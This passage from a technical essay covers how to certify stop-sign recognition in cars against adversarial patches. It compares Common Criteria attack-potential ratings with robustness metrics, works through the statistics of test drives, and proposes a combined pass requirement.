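The correlations also leave out smart cards, which often have to meet the highest AVA_VAN levels. The smart-card industry rarely reports flaws to the database, and the program found only 23 affected smart-card certificates, 16 with ROCA and 7 with another flaw. A study of certified road-sign recognisers would also lack data on flaws unless researchers recorded successful adversarial patches in a shared catalogue.

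Some vendors keep a certificate valid by changing what it covers. The team examined 25 maintenance updates, which let vendors make minor changes without a new evaluation, for products with known flaws. Several justified taking no action on the grounds that the flaw was outside the evaluated part, and the reasons were in a document that outsiders can't read. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of references between certificates, found that some vendors responded to a newly discovered vulnerability by narrowing the scope of certification instead of repairing the product and recertifying it.

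Assumptions can also exclude attacks from an evaluation. One network camera was certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. A developer who assumes that road signs have no stickers on them would similarly exclude sticker attacks from robustness testing.

Janovsky and colleagues also criticise laboratories for keeping their steps, tools and results confidential, which prevents anyone from repeating the tests later. They recommend automated tests that use open tools. Robustness metrics are strongest on this point because the attack programs are often public and a supplier can publish the settings.

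Metrics have no better a record, since AutoAttack lowered nearly all the published figures it was tested on. That result and the 7% don't show that certificates are more reliable, because Croce and Hein attacked every network on their list, whereas Janovsky and colleagues only counted flaws that other people had found and reported. A fair comparison would require attacking a random sample of certified products with similar determination.

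### How far raters agree on effort

The verdict of a penetration test depends on the attack potential score, so a second laboratory needs a similar score to reach the same verdict. A limited search found reports of disagreement between raters, but no study that measures how closely they agree on attack potential or attack feasibility.

Most of these findings come from the car industry. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) cites work by Greiner and colleagues, who found that attack potential ratings were inconsistent and often unrealistic. Analysts interpreted the factor "window of opportunity" very differently. Kamtam and colleagues, cited in the same paper, replaced expert judgement on this factor with a simulation, because it didn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. Schröder and Breier studied machine-learning models for automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot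 express an attacker's effort. The standard for vehicle cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434, may be part of the cause. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who carry out assessments under it, note that it recommends ways to rate feasibility but doesn't specify exactly how to do it.

Suppose that a proficient attacker spends a month on an adversarial patch with public information and ordinary equipment. Time and expertise add up to 7 points. Three evaluators could then disagree about the window of opportunity:

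| Evaluator's reasoning | Points for access | Total | AVA_VAN levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign is on a public road, so access is unlimited | 0 | 7 | none |
| The attacker needs a test car for two weeks | 4 | 11 | 1, 2 |
| The attacker needs a test car for more than a month | 10 | 17 | 1 to 3 |

All three describe the same patch, and each interprets the rules plausibly. Agreeing on an interpretation beforehand would remove this disagreement, but it would not make anyone better at judging attackers.

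Two studies of other scoring systems indicate how large such differences might be. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, who disagreed on basic properties of widespread software flaws, including where an attacker has to be to exploit them. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave a different severity rating. The survey was designed to give each person four flaws, so if the 68% are the people who changed at least one rating, and each rating was equally and independently likely to change, each had about a 25% chance of changing.

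The users' work experience and knowledge of the documentation explained less of the variation than the scoring system itself did, so more training alone would probably not solve the problem. The result also weakens Malacario and colleagues' proposal to derive attack potential automatically from CVSS scores, because the derived scores would reflect the same disagreements.

Raters agreed much better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents. Eight raters used a fixed rubric for AI vulnerabilities after practising on two examples. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 84.6% to 98.0%). That figure isn't corrected for chance, and agreement is easy to reach if most threats belong in the same band. The studies also differed in too many ways to attribute the higher agreement to the practice examples. A laboratory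 network could test at low cost whether such practice helps by having ten evaluators score five patches from full records, before and after they discuss two reference patches.

### What 300 drives without a misreading show

Evaluators also need a rule for deciding how often an attack works. Suppose an evaluator drives past a patched stop sign 300 times, and the car reads the sign correctly every time. If the patch works on a share p of approaches, and each approach is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

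(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the patch works on fewer than about 1% of approaches. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

Under this rule a single misreading fails the product. The laboratory can allow one or two if it drives more often:

| Misreadings allowed | Drives needed to show a rate below 1% | Driving time at three minutes each | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
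|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 15 hours | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 24 hours | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 31 hours | 97% |

The laboratory has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans 300 drives and adds 173 more only if exactly one attack succeeds. A patch with a true success rate of 1% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances to pass, even though the plan looks like the second row.

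The 1% limit also depends on each trial being a new approach. If the evaluator makes ten drives and counts 30 video frames from each as separate trials, the 300 trials are not independent, because the frames within a drive are nearly identical. In the worst case there are only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is 26%.

The bound applies only to the tested conditions. If the laboratory splits the drives equally between noon, dusk and rain, it can state a bound of 1% for that mixture, but only about 3% for each condition separately.

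The result of testing one patch applies only to that patch. If the evaluator instead draws 30 patches at random from a patch-generating program, tries each on ten drives, and none ever works, this suggests that at most about 10% of the program's patches work reliably. But an attacker doesn't have to pick a patch at random. If 2% of the patches work and the attacker can try 100 of them on a car at home, the chance of finding at least one that works is 87%. The laboratory should therefore search for the best patches first and spend most of its drives on those.

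In a talk listed in TAIC Workshop's *Workshop Program*, Giulio Rossolini argues that random variation and deliberate attack test different weaknesses, and recommends considering how probable a failure is as well as whether an attacker can cause one. In the stop-sign test, the patch is a deliberate attack, while the light and the car's exact path vary by chance. The success rate over the 300 drives is an estimate of how often this patch works as the light and path vary.

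### A combined requirement for the stop sign

A limited search also found no study that applies both a penetration test and a robustness metric to the same perception system. Wang and colleagues come close, because they compared published success rates with drives in real cars, but they didn't score the attackers' effort. A useful study would measure the patch robust accuracy of several recognisers, then have two laboratories independently try to break them and record the effort. If accuracy and effort ranked the recognisers in the same order, laboratories could replace some of the driving with calculation.

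In the meantime, a protection profile could combine the two in one requirement. Patel considers it an open problem what a security requirement for a classifier should assert. The following is one possible answer for patches on stop signs, and its numbers are illustrative:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Target | the camera, network, sign memory and dashboard display, in one named software version |
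| Attacker | anyone who sticks a printed patch on up to 5% of a real stop sign, with an attack that scores at most 19 points on the generic table |
| Search | 20 working days with access to the real weights, covering published attacks and at least one attack designed for this product |
| Conditions | approaches at 25 to 35 miles per hour, at noon, at dusk and in rain |
| Trials | the three most effective patches, with 480 approaches each, 160 in each condition |
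| Misreading | the display shows a speed limit, or no stop sign, when the car is 10 metres from the sign |
| Pass mark | at most one misreading in 480 approaches for each patch |
| Control | the same search and printing method also produces a patch that fools a named public detector on the test road |
| Re-test | after a change to the target that lowers its patch robust accuracy by more than 2 points; after someone publishes a relevant attack within the 19 points; and at least once a year |

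The limit of 19 points corresponds to AVA_VAN level 4. It covers the attack in the earlier example where an expert builds the patch on a proxy model, which scored 15. Car makers could use the same attacks in their own risk analysis. On the five-step scale in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the three highest feasibility ratings cover attacks of up to 19 points.

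The evaluator gets the weights to search faster, although an attacker may not have them. If a patch breaks the limit, the evaluator tries to make an equally effective one without the weights. If this attack succeeds and rates 19 points or fewer, the product fails. If only the patch made with the secret weights works, and that attack rates 22 points, the product passes and the evaluator reports a residual vulnerability.

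The driving takes 24 hours per patch, or 72 hours for all three. Testing a weak product takes less time, because the evaluator can stop driving after a patch's second success. A product that each of the three patches fools on 0.1% of approaches would pass about 77% of the time.

The metric reduces the driving needed for re-testing. Without it, a supplier that retrains its network every month would need 864 hours of driving a year. The laboratory can instead search for patches on each new version overnight, recalculate the patch robust accuracy, and drive again only if the figure has fallen by more than 2 points. Because a small fall on the bare network could accompany a larger one in the car, the requirement still includes a full test every year.

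### The combined requirement and the four questions

The pass mark is fixed before the test, including details that laboratories and developers would otherwise argue about, such as what counts as a misreading. The statistics don't show that 1% is an acceptable limit. A patch at that limit would still mislead some cars every day on a busy road, and whoever writes the protection profile would have to decide whether that is acceptable. Proving a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 drives per patch, or 150 hours, without a single successful attack.

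A second laboratory can repeat the drives with the same print files, but it may not reach the same verdict. If a patch's true success rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the product passes that patch's test only about 31% of the time, and two laboratories would agree just 57% of the time, even with identical patches. At a rate of 0.1%, they would agree about 85% of the time. The first laboratory should therefore report its counts as well as its verdict, so that others can add their own drives to the total.

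The search for patches is less repeatable than the drives, because one team may be better at it than another. The control can detect a broken procedure but not a mediocre one. A log of the attacks tried, with the computing time and best result for each, would at least let another evaluator look for gaps. Publishing the print files too would make the test fully open, but a patch that failed on this car may work on another. The laboratory could instead share the files only with the certification body and other accredited laboratories, but ordinary buyers would then still have to rely on those laboratories.

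The requirement covers only one printed patch on a stop sign, in three kinds of weather and light, by attackers up to a stated strength. It doesn't cover fake stop signs, which the car's memory makes more dangerous, or an attacker who replaces the model file. A buyer can read these limits in the table but couldn't infer them from a robust accuracy of 61% or the word "certified".

The claim can still become outdated between tests if attack tools improve. The requirement should therefore state who watches for new attacks, how often they look, and how soon after a discovery the laboratory must retest the car. Each published result should also give the date of the search, so that a driver whose car passed eleven months ago knows the laboratory has not tried any patch invented since.
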